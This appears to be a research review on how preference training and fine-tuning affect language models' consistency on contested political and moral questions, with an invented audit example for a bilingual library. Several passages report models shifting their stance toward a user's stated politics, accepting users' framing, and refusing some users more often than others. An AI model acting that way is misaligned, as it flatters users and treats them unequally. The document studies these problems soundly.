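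The size of the change from the base model is less certain. GPT-4o had to label any answer that avoided a stance as neutral, so some of the base models' neutral answers may have been off topic.

### Why preference training usually changed little

The team then trained the models further with DPO, SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO), and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. With two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, they found "minimal to no" drift in the models' stances.

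Some of the team's figures don't fit that description well. SimPO training on UltraFeedback raised support for action on climate change by .27, more than training on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The neutral share fell by between .05 and .24 in all nine combinations of three methods and three topics. Preference training may therefore have undone some of the neutrality that a model had learned from SFT.

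Still, most of the changes were small, and Bhatia and colleagues suspected the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone. The quantity that DPO tries to increase for each pair shows why this matters:

gap = β × ( ln[P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)] − ln[P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)] )

P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability that the SFT model gave it, and β is a constant. If both answers in a pair support immigration, making supportive answers more likely would increase both terms by similar amounts and hardly change the gap between them. Training on such a pair can make a model's answers longer, but it can do little to change its stance on immigration.

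To test this explanation, the team built a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt clearly disagreed. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset always labeled the supportive answer as preferred, and the other always labeled it as rejected. The table shows how much the share of answers on the preferred side changed in the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat.

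| Topic and preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +.53 | +.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +.08 | +.46 | +.02 |
| Abortion, support | −.01 | +.84 | +.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +.01 | +.90 | 0 |
| Death penalty, support | 0 | +.30 | −.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +.14 | +.81 | −.01 |

DPO could make the same model firmly support or firmly oppose abortion, but DPO with the ordinary UltraFeedback pairs had changed no share by more than .13 on the three topics reported. This is good evidence that preference training can change a model's stance and that ordinary preference data mostly provides no training signal for such a change.

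The differences between the three methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its built-in penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and SimPO's to a fixed margin beyond which a pair has little further influence. But they also used a learning rate for DPO, which controls the size of each adjustment, that was twenty times as high as for the other two. That alone could have put DPO first. PPO did not always leave stances alone, either. In models that had been through SFT on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by .37 when opposing answers were preferred. (The appendix prints identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model in this experiment, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.)

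### The same average with different consistency

All these figures are average stances, so they are only indirect evidence about consistency. If 60% of a model's answers on immigration are neutral and 40% are supportive, the model might take the same stance each time it is asked a given question, or its stance might vary on every question. The team also asked each question in only one wording, so even the individual answers couldn't show whether a paraphrase would have changed them.

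The study shows that SFT can change a model's stance quickly, and that the direction depends on the training examples. SFT is also a reasonable stage to check for a change in consistency, though the change may not happen there.

### Models released at every stage

A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of tuning. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used six base models, including three from such developers (OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5). The task, which has a right answer, was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock scored how well the probabilities of the two answers separated human texts from AI texts. A score of zero means no separation, and a negative score means that the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

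On summaries of textbook chapters, OLMo 2's score fell from −0.12 as a base model to −0.50 after SFT, then stayed close to that, at −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. Apertus's score fell from +0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and then hardly changed. Most of the other results also changed mainly at SFT. One exception was the instruction version of OLMo 3, which got worse at judging short chat messages only after DPO.

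Tuning sometimes improved judgments. Several base models were poor at judging whether negated statements, such as that a city is not in China, were true, and tuning fixed this. Laubrock's results, from different models and a different task, therefore support the idea that answers change most during SFT, but not that the change is always for the worse.

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2 on survey questions, which come closer to contested opinions. They asked the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer. Tuning brought these estimates closer to people's real answers on the World Values Survey but moved them further away on a survey of American opinion and another about science and health.

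That measures accuracy about people, not consistency. Elsewhere in the study, the team asked questions with five paraphrased prompts, but used them to estimate the spread of a model's answers and left them out of the comparison of training stages.

### Four possible causes

Finding that answers change mostly during SFT would not explain why they become inconsistent. Earlier sections raised several possible causes, which would lead to different results.

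| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Answers become more certain | Inconsistency scores rise, but the preferred answer flips no more often |
| Only some wordings trigger a neutral answer | Most changes are between neutrality and one side, not between opposite sides |
| The model leans towards yes or no | Reversed questions get contradictory answers, but paraphrases don't |
| Training examples conflict | Answers vary most on topics where the examples take both sides |

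More than one of these could be true at once, and different causes could dominate in different tests.

### More certain answers

The evidence that tuning makes models more certain is strong. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it with a number they call the branching factor:

branching factor = e^(average entropy per token)

The branching factor is roughly the number of equally plausible next tokens a model is choosing between. A factor of 2 could be an even choice between two words. Two words with probabilities of .95 and .05 would give a factor of about 1.2.

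In Llama 2 and Llama 3, tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of some outputs it fell from 12 to 1.2. The start matters most for multiple-choice questions, where the first token is the answer. However, the models were tested on tasks such as writing news and stories or answering knowledge questions, so the size of the drop may differ for opinions.

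It is less clear how much of the narrowing comes from each stage. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, reports a ratio for OLMo 2 that compares the base model with the version after DPO, so the ratio combines the effects of SFT and DPO.

Laubrock also found this pattern in the answers themselves, which varied more in the tuned models than in the base models. Laubrock measured them in log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's, which is 0 when both are equally likely. Among texts of the same kind, the typical spread in log-odds was .21 to .53 in the base models and .61 to 2.89 in the tuned ones.

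More extreme log-odds can raise an inconsistency score without changing any preferred answer. Suppose a base model's log-odds for five wordings range from −.4 to .4, so its probability of "yes" ranges from .40 to .60. If tuning multiplies each of these log-odds by five, the probabilities will range from .12 to .88. The inconsistency score will be much higher, but the model will still prefer the same answer for each wording.

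Multiplying the log-odds probably accounts for a good part of the Stanford gap, but it doesn't explain why tuned Llama 3 answers more consistently across paraphrases. Multiplication alone would have made its answers less consistent, so tuning must also have made its answers to different wordings of a question more similar.

Some of a tuned model's extra certainty may already be present in its base model. When Yang and colleagues started a base model's output with a few words in the style of a tuned model, its branching factor also dropped quickly. They suggest that tuning mainly steers a model onto predictable paths it had already learned. If so, part of the gap between base and tuned models could depend on how each one's answer begins, and a comparison should give both the same opening.

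### Neutral answers to some wordings only

A model that has learned to avoid taking political positions can do so only when it recognises that a question is political. It might give a disclaimer when asked whether euthanasia should be legal, but a plain yes when asked whether a dying patient should be able to choose when to die.

A model could learn this habit from WildChat. Most of the dataset's relevant conversations were neutral, but more than a quarter were not, so a model trained on it would be trained on both kinds of answer. Osman and colleagues' comparison of politicians' posts also fits this explanation, since the tuned models no longer looked less consistent than their base models once the team left out neutral answers.

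Neutral answers can't easily explain the original Stanford result, because those questions offered only two answers and adding an option to abstain made little difference. They are a likely cause of inconsistency in written replies and in tests with a neutral option, but an unlikely one in tests that require the model to pick a side.

Bhatia and colleagues could test whether this is the cause with little extra work by rewording their 550 questions and checking whether the same ones still get neutral answers.

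### A lean towards yes or no

In the experiment with reversed moral dilemmas, the chat version of Llama 3.1 leaned towards "no" but its base model did not, which suggests that tuning creates the lean.

But other base models lean heavily toward one answer. In the authorship test, Laubrock found that a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 cases, counting base and tuned models together. Base OLMo 2 called 89% of the short chat messages AI-written when the options came in one order and none of them when the order was reversed. Tuning may change which way a model leans, or how strongly, more often than it creates a lean.

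Alpaca's supportive examples differ slightly from a habit of saying yes. For instance, a model that supports immigration has to answer no when a test question asks whether to "close the gates and stop immigration". A tendency to favor one answer would explain contradictions on reversed questions well, but it would explain changes between paraphrases poorly, because the same answer means the same thing for each paraphrase. This tendency also seems to have had little effect on the Stanford averages.

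### Conflicting examples

Training data for a chat model comes from many people and, increasingly, from several other models. If some examples favour euthanasia and others oppose it, a tuned model might follow whichever examples a question's wording most resembles, though there is little evidence for this.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tested whether models' answers about 32 United States Supreme Court cases, on topics such as abortion and voting rights, reflected their training text. They searched OLMo's pretraining text for documents about each case and had Llama 3 rate whether each document supported the court's decision. These ratings correlated fairly well with OLMo's own leanings, at .57 for its SFT version and .63 for its final version.

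They found no significant link with OLMo's tuning data. But only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the SFT data, and only 10 had any in the preference data. With ten cases, a correlation has to be above about .63 to be significant, so even a link as strong as the one with the pretraining text could have been missed. Averages would also hide the conflict, because fifty documents for a decision and fifty against it have the same average as a hundred neutral ones.

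The finding about pretraining text may be compatible with the claim that SFT sets a model's stance, though the two seem to conflict, because Xu and colleagues made the models choose a side and Bhatia and colleagues let them stay neutral. SFT could determine how readily a model takes a side, while pretraining text influences which side it takes.

Laubrock offers some evidence that a few examples can have a large effect. The experiment fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether news texts were written by humans or AI. The model got better at telling human from AI text in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on short chats it now tended to get the answer backwards. The added examples were consistent with one another, but what the model learned from news led to wrong answers on chats. Something similar could happen with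 opinions if a model learns from formal questions to favour one side and is then asked a casual one.

The idea that conflicting examples cause inconsistency is still a guess. A direct test would reuse the synthetic pairs on abortion, marking the supportive answer as better for half the prompts and the opposing answer as better for the rest. If the guess is right, the resulting model should change its answer between paraphrases more often than a model trained to prefer only one side.

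### The missing experiment

None of the studies in this section compares a model's answers to paraphrases of contested questions after each stage of training. Ceron and colleagues came closest by testing OLMo 3 at four points in its training, but their scores don't distinguish answers that change between paraphrases from indecision.

Researchers could extend the test proposed earlier for base and tuned models to every stage of training, and it would take little compute. Putting the 654 checked English wordings from the Stanford dataset to the four versions of OLMo 2, with the answers in both orders, takes 5,232 prompts. Every version should get the same plain prompt, as in Laubrock's main comparison, because if only the tuned versions got a chat layout, researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of training.

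Comparing training stages would require more than one set of instructions, because a stage that seems to cause inconsistency under one set could look harmless under another. When Laubrock moved the question from after the text to before it, the measured effect of tuning changed by .30 on average for a given model and type of text. The average size of the effect was only .43.

The researchers would again count flips separately from indecision, then repeat the test with a neutral option and with reversed questions. If SFT raised the inconsistency scores but not the number of flips, the likely cause would be that the model had become more certain of its answers. If flips became more common only after DPO, the researchers should look for the cause in the preference data.

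OLMo 3's developers also released a version with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without SFT. If that version became as inconsistent about euthanasia as the ordinary chat model, SFT examples could not be the only cause.

Published models provide only one training run per stage, so a difference between two stages could be due to chance. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the stage that seems responsible with the same data and different random starting points, as Laubrock did three times for each condition in the training experiment. They could then remove or balance the examples on one topic and see whether the model's answers on that topic became more consistent.

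## Using these models in communities that disagree

A developer who knows which stage of training makes a model's answers vary still has to decide which variation to remove. If a chatbot supports legal euthanasia in one town and opposes it in the next, it may be unreliable, or it may be giving each town the view most people there hold. Whether that is a fault depends on what people want from the chatbot.

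### Three aims

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) describe three kinds of model that could serve people who disagree. An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. The researchers contrast these models with current training, which fits a model to an average of people's preferences.

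Someone deploying a model can aim to give everyone the same answer, give everyone a balanced account, or give answers that reflect each community. Steering a model and matching a population's answers are two ways to pursue the last aim. The table shows what counts as a fault under each aim.

| What the model does | Same answer for everyone | Balanced account for everyone | Answers that reflect each community |
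|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its stance when someone rewords or reverses the question | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Always takes the same side | Fine | Fault | Fine only where the community takes that side |
| Takes different sides in two communities | Fault | Fault | Fine if the communities really differ |
| Always gives both sides | Fine | Fine | Fault where the community has a clear view |

Stance changes after a rewording or a reversal are faults under all three aims, so a developer can work on them without first deciding what the model is for. Under distributional pluralism, individual answers should vary, but the share of answers on each side should stay the same when the question is reworded. For example, if 70% of a town supports legal euthanasia, the model should support it in 70% of its answers there, so two neighbors who ask the same question will get opposite answers 42% of the time.

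Giving everyone the same answer is the easiest aim to test, and Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, call consistency an uncontroversial ethical requirement for an adviser. But somebody has to choose the answer, and a slanted choice would reach every user. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model too firmly set on one outlook fails the people who don't share it.

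A balanced account helps people think through a question without choosing a winner, but developers still have to decide which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If developers choose badly, the model will present a fringe claim as one of two equal sides. A view with 30% support in one community and 2% in another could belong in the account for the first but not the second, so even a balanced account might have to vary between communities.

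Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes letting the people who disagree judge whether an answer is neutral. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. Suppose 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents approve of one answer about euthanasia, while 60% of each approve of another. The average is the same, but the second answer does better on Stray's test because the two sides approve equally. The test requires asking people, which is slower than asking another model.

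Developers have also begun to train models directly to give balanced answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several defensible perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers.

When a model's answers reflect each community, people don't have to accept the outlook of a distant company. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting models to particular cultures as a popular use of steering. But a description such as "rural Catholics" can reduce a varied group to a stereotype, and someone who disagrees with their neighbors still gets their neighbors' view. A model that matches a population also reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. A change in the output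 is weak evidence of success. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can respond to a group's name without representing the group faithfully.

### What developers and the US government ask for

The two companies with published tests mostly aim for balance by default. Under the standard in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), a model may mirror a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should not change with the slant of the prompt. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A second model scores the replies for five faults, including amplifying the user's slant, covering one side more than the other and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate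 bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, which measures whether both requests in a pair get similarly helpful responses. Yet only 46% of its responses acknowledged an opposing view. Both results are possible because a model can write an equally good essay for each side, while each user sees only one of them. The even-handedness score is therefore a better measure of whether users are treated equally than of whether each user gets a balanced account.

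Anthropic's test focuses on American politics, and each exchange in it is one prompt and one reply. Businesses that build on Claude through the programming interface can also override Anthropic's balanced defaults to reflect their own values. Neither company reports how often a model's stance changes when a question is reworded neutrally.

The memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires American federal agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new contracts for language models. The neutrality principle still allows partisan judgments that a user has prompted. Agencies that want more assurance may ask vendors for test results, for example on pairs of political prompts, and Vought notes that some cases will need comparisons across languages. The Department of Energy (2026) has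 issued a letter implementing the memorandum, which expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

### Why a base model is no substitute

If tuning makes answers less consistent, a community might consider going back to the base model. Sorensen and colleagues give a seemingly good argument for this. Text prediction rewards a model for giving each answer about as often as its training text does, so a base model should reflect the views of the people who wrote that text, while tuning doesn't reward a model for matching its training text in this way.

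Researchers compared models' answer probabilities with people's survey answers, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two match. Fine-tuning raised the distance from Americans' answers from .37 to .53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from .36 to .52 for Gemma 7B. The distance rose in every other comparison except GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the researchers were unsure whether the supposed base model was one.

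However, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed, a base model can seem representative merely because it splits its answers about evenly. Suppose 70% of a community answers yes to a question. A model that always splits evenly between yes and no is .14 away from the community, while a model that always gives the majority's answer is .34 away.

The figures for different countries suggest that indecision explains some of the similarity here too. Base Gemma was almost equally far from Japanese, American and German answers (.33, .36 and .35). Japanese and American answers were only .26 apart. If these distances were all calculated the same way, the American public's answers matched Japan's better than any of the models' did.

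A base model is also poorly suited to the other aims. It may continue a political sentence in a partisan voice, as base Llama 3.1 did in Tam's experiment, and it has not been trained to follow an instruction to give both sides. Tuned Llama 70B was far better than its base model at predicting Swiss politicians' answers from their earlier ones. A community that wants a model to reflect its views needs one that can use what it has been told in this way, even though the tuned model was more sensitive to paraphrasing.

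### Models that move towards the user's politics

Users often reveal their politics without asking for an answer to match. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how ten tuned models respond to such cues on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one experiment they changed politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", in another they built a partisan assumption into the question, and in a third they left the question unchanged but added a description of the user. They scored the models' stances on a five-point scale.

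Loaded terms and assumptions both moved answers in the direction they signaled. The average difference between opposing versions was 0.74 points for loaded terms and 1.14 points for assumptions. Loaded terms alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and in 4.2% for the three commercial models.

The models behind those averages differed widely. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna reversed its stance in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. The models with downloadable weights reversed less often in written answers (9.8% of pairs) than in multiple choice (24.0%), though the written figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model labeled the replies.

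These reversals are not directly comparable with reversals between neutral paraphrases. "Illegal immigrants" implies a judgment that "undocumented migrants" doesn't. The versions with different assumptions made different claims, so a model could agree with both without contradicting itself.

The experiment with user descriptions is cleaner because the question stays the same. The team built 2,700 profiles that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. The table shows the gap between the average answers to liberal and conservative users, for the models whose gaps the team reports in the text.

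| Model | Gap on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.47 |
| Command A | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.61 |

Stated ideology mattered far more than anything else in the profile. Race, gender, age and education had small and uneven effects, which should somewhat reassure people who worry that models guess a user's politics from demographics.

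Saying that the model is adapting to its community is a weak defense of the gap, because the user did not ask for a liberal or conservative answer and the study did not check whether the shifted answers matched what liberals and conservatives think. Under the other two aims, the gap is a fault, because someone who mentions their politics while asking about immigration policy should not get a different stance or selection of arguments as a result.

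Models can also treat users unequally by failing to answer some of them more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts with a user description, even after repeated attempts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. The team therefore left it out of that analysis. Comparing only the stances it gave would miss this difference.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested only in English, and they included no base models, so they can't say whether tuning produced this behavior. Huang and Cai found that most of their base models already gave way to the user under moral pressure, which is a reason for caution about attributing the behavior to tuning.

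### How inconsistent advice affects people

Varying answers matter more if they influence people. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each participant before asking about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a switch can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge.

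The advice changed people's judgments in both dilemmas and reversed the majority's view in the bridge dilemma. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Most participants (80%) said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But participants' guesses about what they would have thought still differed according to the advice they had read, so they seem to have underestimated its effect.

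The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as they had planned, analyzed only the 767 who correctly recalled both the adviser and the advice. Advice may have more influence on people who remember it, so the effect on an ordinary user could be smaller. The experiment shows that contradictory advice can push different people in different directions, but because each participant saw only one answer, it doesn't show what happens when someone notices the contradiction.

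Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice had effects on decisions similar to those of expert advice, in two studies with 1,925 people. Some decisions were resistant, particularly those driven by negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people talked to a chatbot, with shifts in moral judgment that grew over the following two weeks. The chatbot had instructions to change people's minds, so the result is better evidence about deliberate persuasion than about a model whose advice varies by accident.

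It is less clear that agreeable chatbots polarize people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared people who initially leaned in opposite directions on a task and found depolarizing effects. If a flattering model had reinforced each person's leaning, the two groups' choices should have moved further apart. A model that shifts towards each user's politics may therefore treat users unequally without polarizing them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not measure effects on users.

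### Training a model to treat opposing sides alike

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to handle opposing political topics the same way. Their test pairs topics such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and has the model argue for and against each.

The team uses two measures. For sentiment consistency, a judge model compares the two answers in a pair for differences in rhetoric, such as caveats on only one side. For helpfulness consistency, a judge scores how directly and substantively each answer meets the request. The team wanted both because a model could easily do well on the first by hedging on everything, which would make it useless, or on the second by arguing whatever case the user requests, which would make each answer slanted.

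The training uses reinforcement learning on roughly 500 prompts for each measure. For the sentiment prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on the topic. It then rates the trained model's answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward at 3. The reward depends on the kind of prompt:

helpfulness prompt: reward = helpfulness

sentiment prompt: reward = balance × helpfulness

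Because the balance and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer that helps nobody scores 1 × 0 = 0. Adding them would give it 1, so a model could raise its score with balanced but useless answers.

The team applied this to Qwen3-14B, which is already a tuned model, and used GPT-5.5 to judge the results so that the same judge was not used for both training and evaluation.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
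|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | 82% | 98% |

The trained model beat every larger commercial model in the comparison. The best of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for sentiment and 87.6% for helpfulness. The even-handedness result is the most persuasive because Anthropic's prompts differ a lot from those used in training. By contrast, adding Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions to Claude models' prompts raised sentiment consistency but lowered helpfulness by about as much.

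The name "helpfulness consistency" is slightly misleading, because the judge scores each answer separately and the team averages the scores. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both. The 51.6% before training could therefore describe either. A score of 95.1% allows much less unequal treatment, since at most about one pair in ten could have full help for one side and none for the other.

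The reward for balance moves each answer towards a midpoint rather than comparing two answers. The midpoint depends on what Gemini classifies as left and right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that an unbalanced pair of examples would teach the model a skewed midpoint. All 50 topic pairs come from American or Western politics, so a community with different political divisions would need its own pairs. The team did not test paraphrases or prompts in which users state their politics. They suggest that the same method could reduce flattery by using one flattering and one contrarian example, but they haven't tried it.

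### More consistent but easier to lead

A model can become more consistent in one respect and less reliable in another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue better about moral dilemmas. They call the starting model "Base", which is confusing here because it was already instruction-tuned. Their experiment compares that model with a further-trained version, so it can't show what the original tuning did.

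Researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and asked a model for arguments from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged every pair in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions.

| Result | Before extra training | After extra training |
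|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training more than halved how often the model's answer flipped when the options in an ambiguous dilemma were presented in both orders. But the model also accepted the user's framing more often, was no less likely to side with whoever told the story, and got slightly worse at the fables. A larger judge model confirmed the rise in framing acceptance, though the two judges gave different estimates of how common it was.

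The pattern also appeared without training. When the team put four carefully chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, order flips fell to 2.1% and framing acceptance rose to 29.0%. The researchers suggest that a model pushed to give a verdict uses the most readily available premise, which is the user's. Someone who describes a quarrel as a betrayal would then get a firm and repeatable answer about a betrayal that may never have happened.

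The consistency also did not extend to judging human-written arguments. In 38.5% of cases, the trained model's preference between two arguments depended on their order, up from 29.9% before training.

The study used a single small model, with one run of the main training and one of each variant. The training rewarded argument quality, and order flips fell as a by-product, so the study doesn't show that rewarding consistency itself makes a model easier to lead. It also doesn't contradict Phan and colleagues, who rewarded and measured different things. But it gives a good reason to test any newly consistent model on changes that its training didn't cover.

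### An audit for two communities

Suppose a library in a bilingual city wants to offer a chatbot to its English-speaking and Spanish-speaking residents, who disagree about some policies. The library collects 100 yes-or-no questions on contested topics and prepares a paraphrase and a reversed version of each. Bilingual residents check that each version means the same thing in both languages. In each language, the chatbot answers every original question twice and each paraphrase and reversed version once, for a total of 800 written replies.

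Residents label each reply as support, opposition, neutral or refusal. Neutral and refusal need separate labels because a reply can sound neutral without engaging with the request. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that a grader sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but had this fault. The results in the table are invented. Each row compares the stances on 100 original questions with those on another version of the questions, after converting answers to reversed questions to the side they support.

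| Change to the question | Same label | Flip between sides | Neutral in one version only | Refusal in one version only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, English | 94 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| None, Spanish | 91 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Reworded, English | 84 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Reworded, Spanish | 80 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Reversed, English | 76 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Reversed, Spanish | 73 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| English to Spanish | 58 | 18 | 12 | 12 |

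Five flips after rewording are not clearly more than the two that occurred when nothing changed, so the library shouldn't make much of them without testing more questions. The flips after reversal are a more serious problem. The library should look at each of the 14 in English, and if the chatbot said "no" to both versions in 12 of them, the likely cause is a lean towards "no".

Switching languages produced 18 flips, about 12 more than rewording within a language did. Those extra flips could come from the chatbot or from translations that the residents misjudged. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

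The library also needs the totals for the original questions, because two matching labels can hide a problem.

| | Takes a side | Neutral | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62 | 34 | 4 |
| Spanish | 67 | 19 | 14 |

If the library wants to give everyone the same answer, it needs to fix the answers to all 42 questions whose labels differ between languages. The 18 flips are the worst, but a Spanish speaker who gets a refusal where an English speaker gets an answer can also fairly complain.

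The chatbot does much worse if the library wants a balanced account. It took a side on 62 questions in English and 67 in Spanish, and on many of these it took the same side in both languages, so perfect consistency would not have made its answers balanced. The neutral replies also need checking, because a reply can be neutral without explaining either side. The library could ask residents on both sides whether the replies represent them fairly.

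If the chatbot's answers are meant to reflect each community, interpreting the flips requires a survey of residents. Suppose the survey shows that the two majorities disagree on 20 of the 100 questions, and that 8 of the chatbot's 18 flips fall on those questions and match the majority in each language. The other 10 flips are on questions where the majorities agree, and on the remaining 12 questions where they disagree, the chatbot gives the same answer in both languages.
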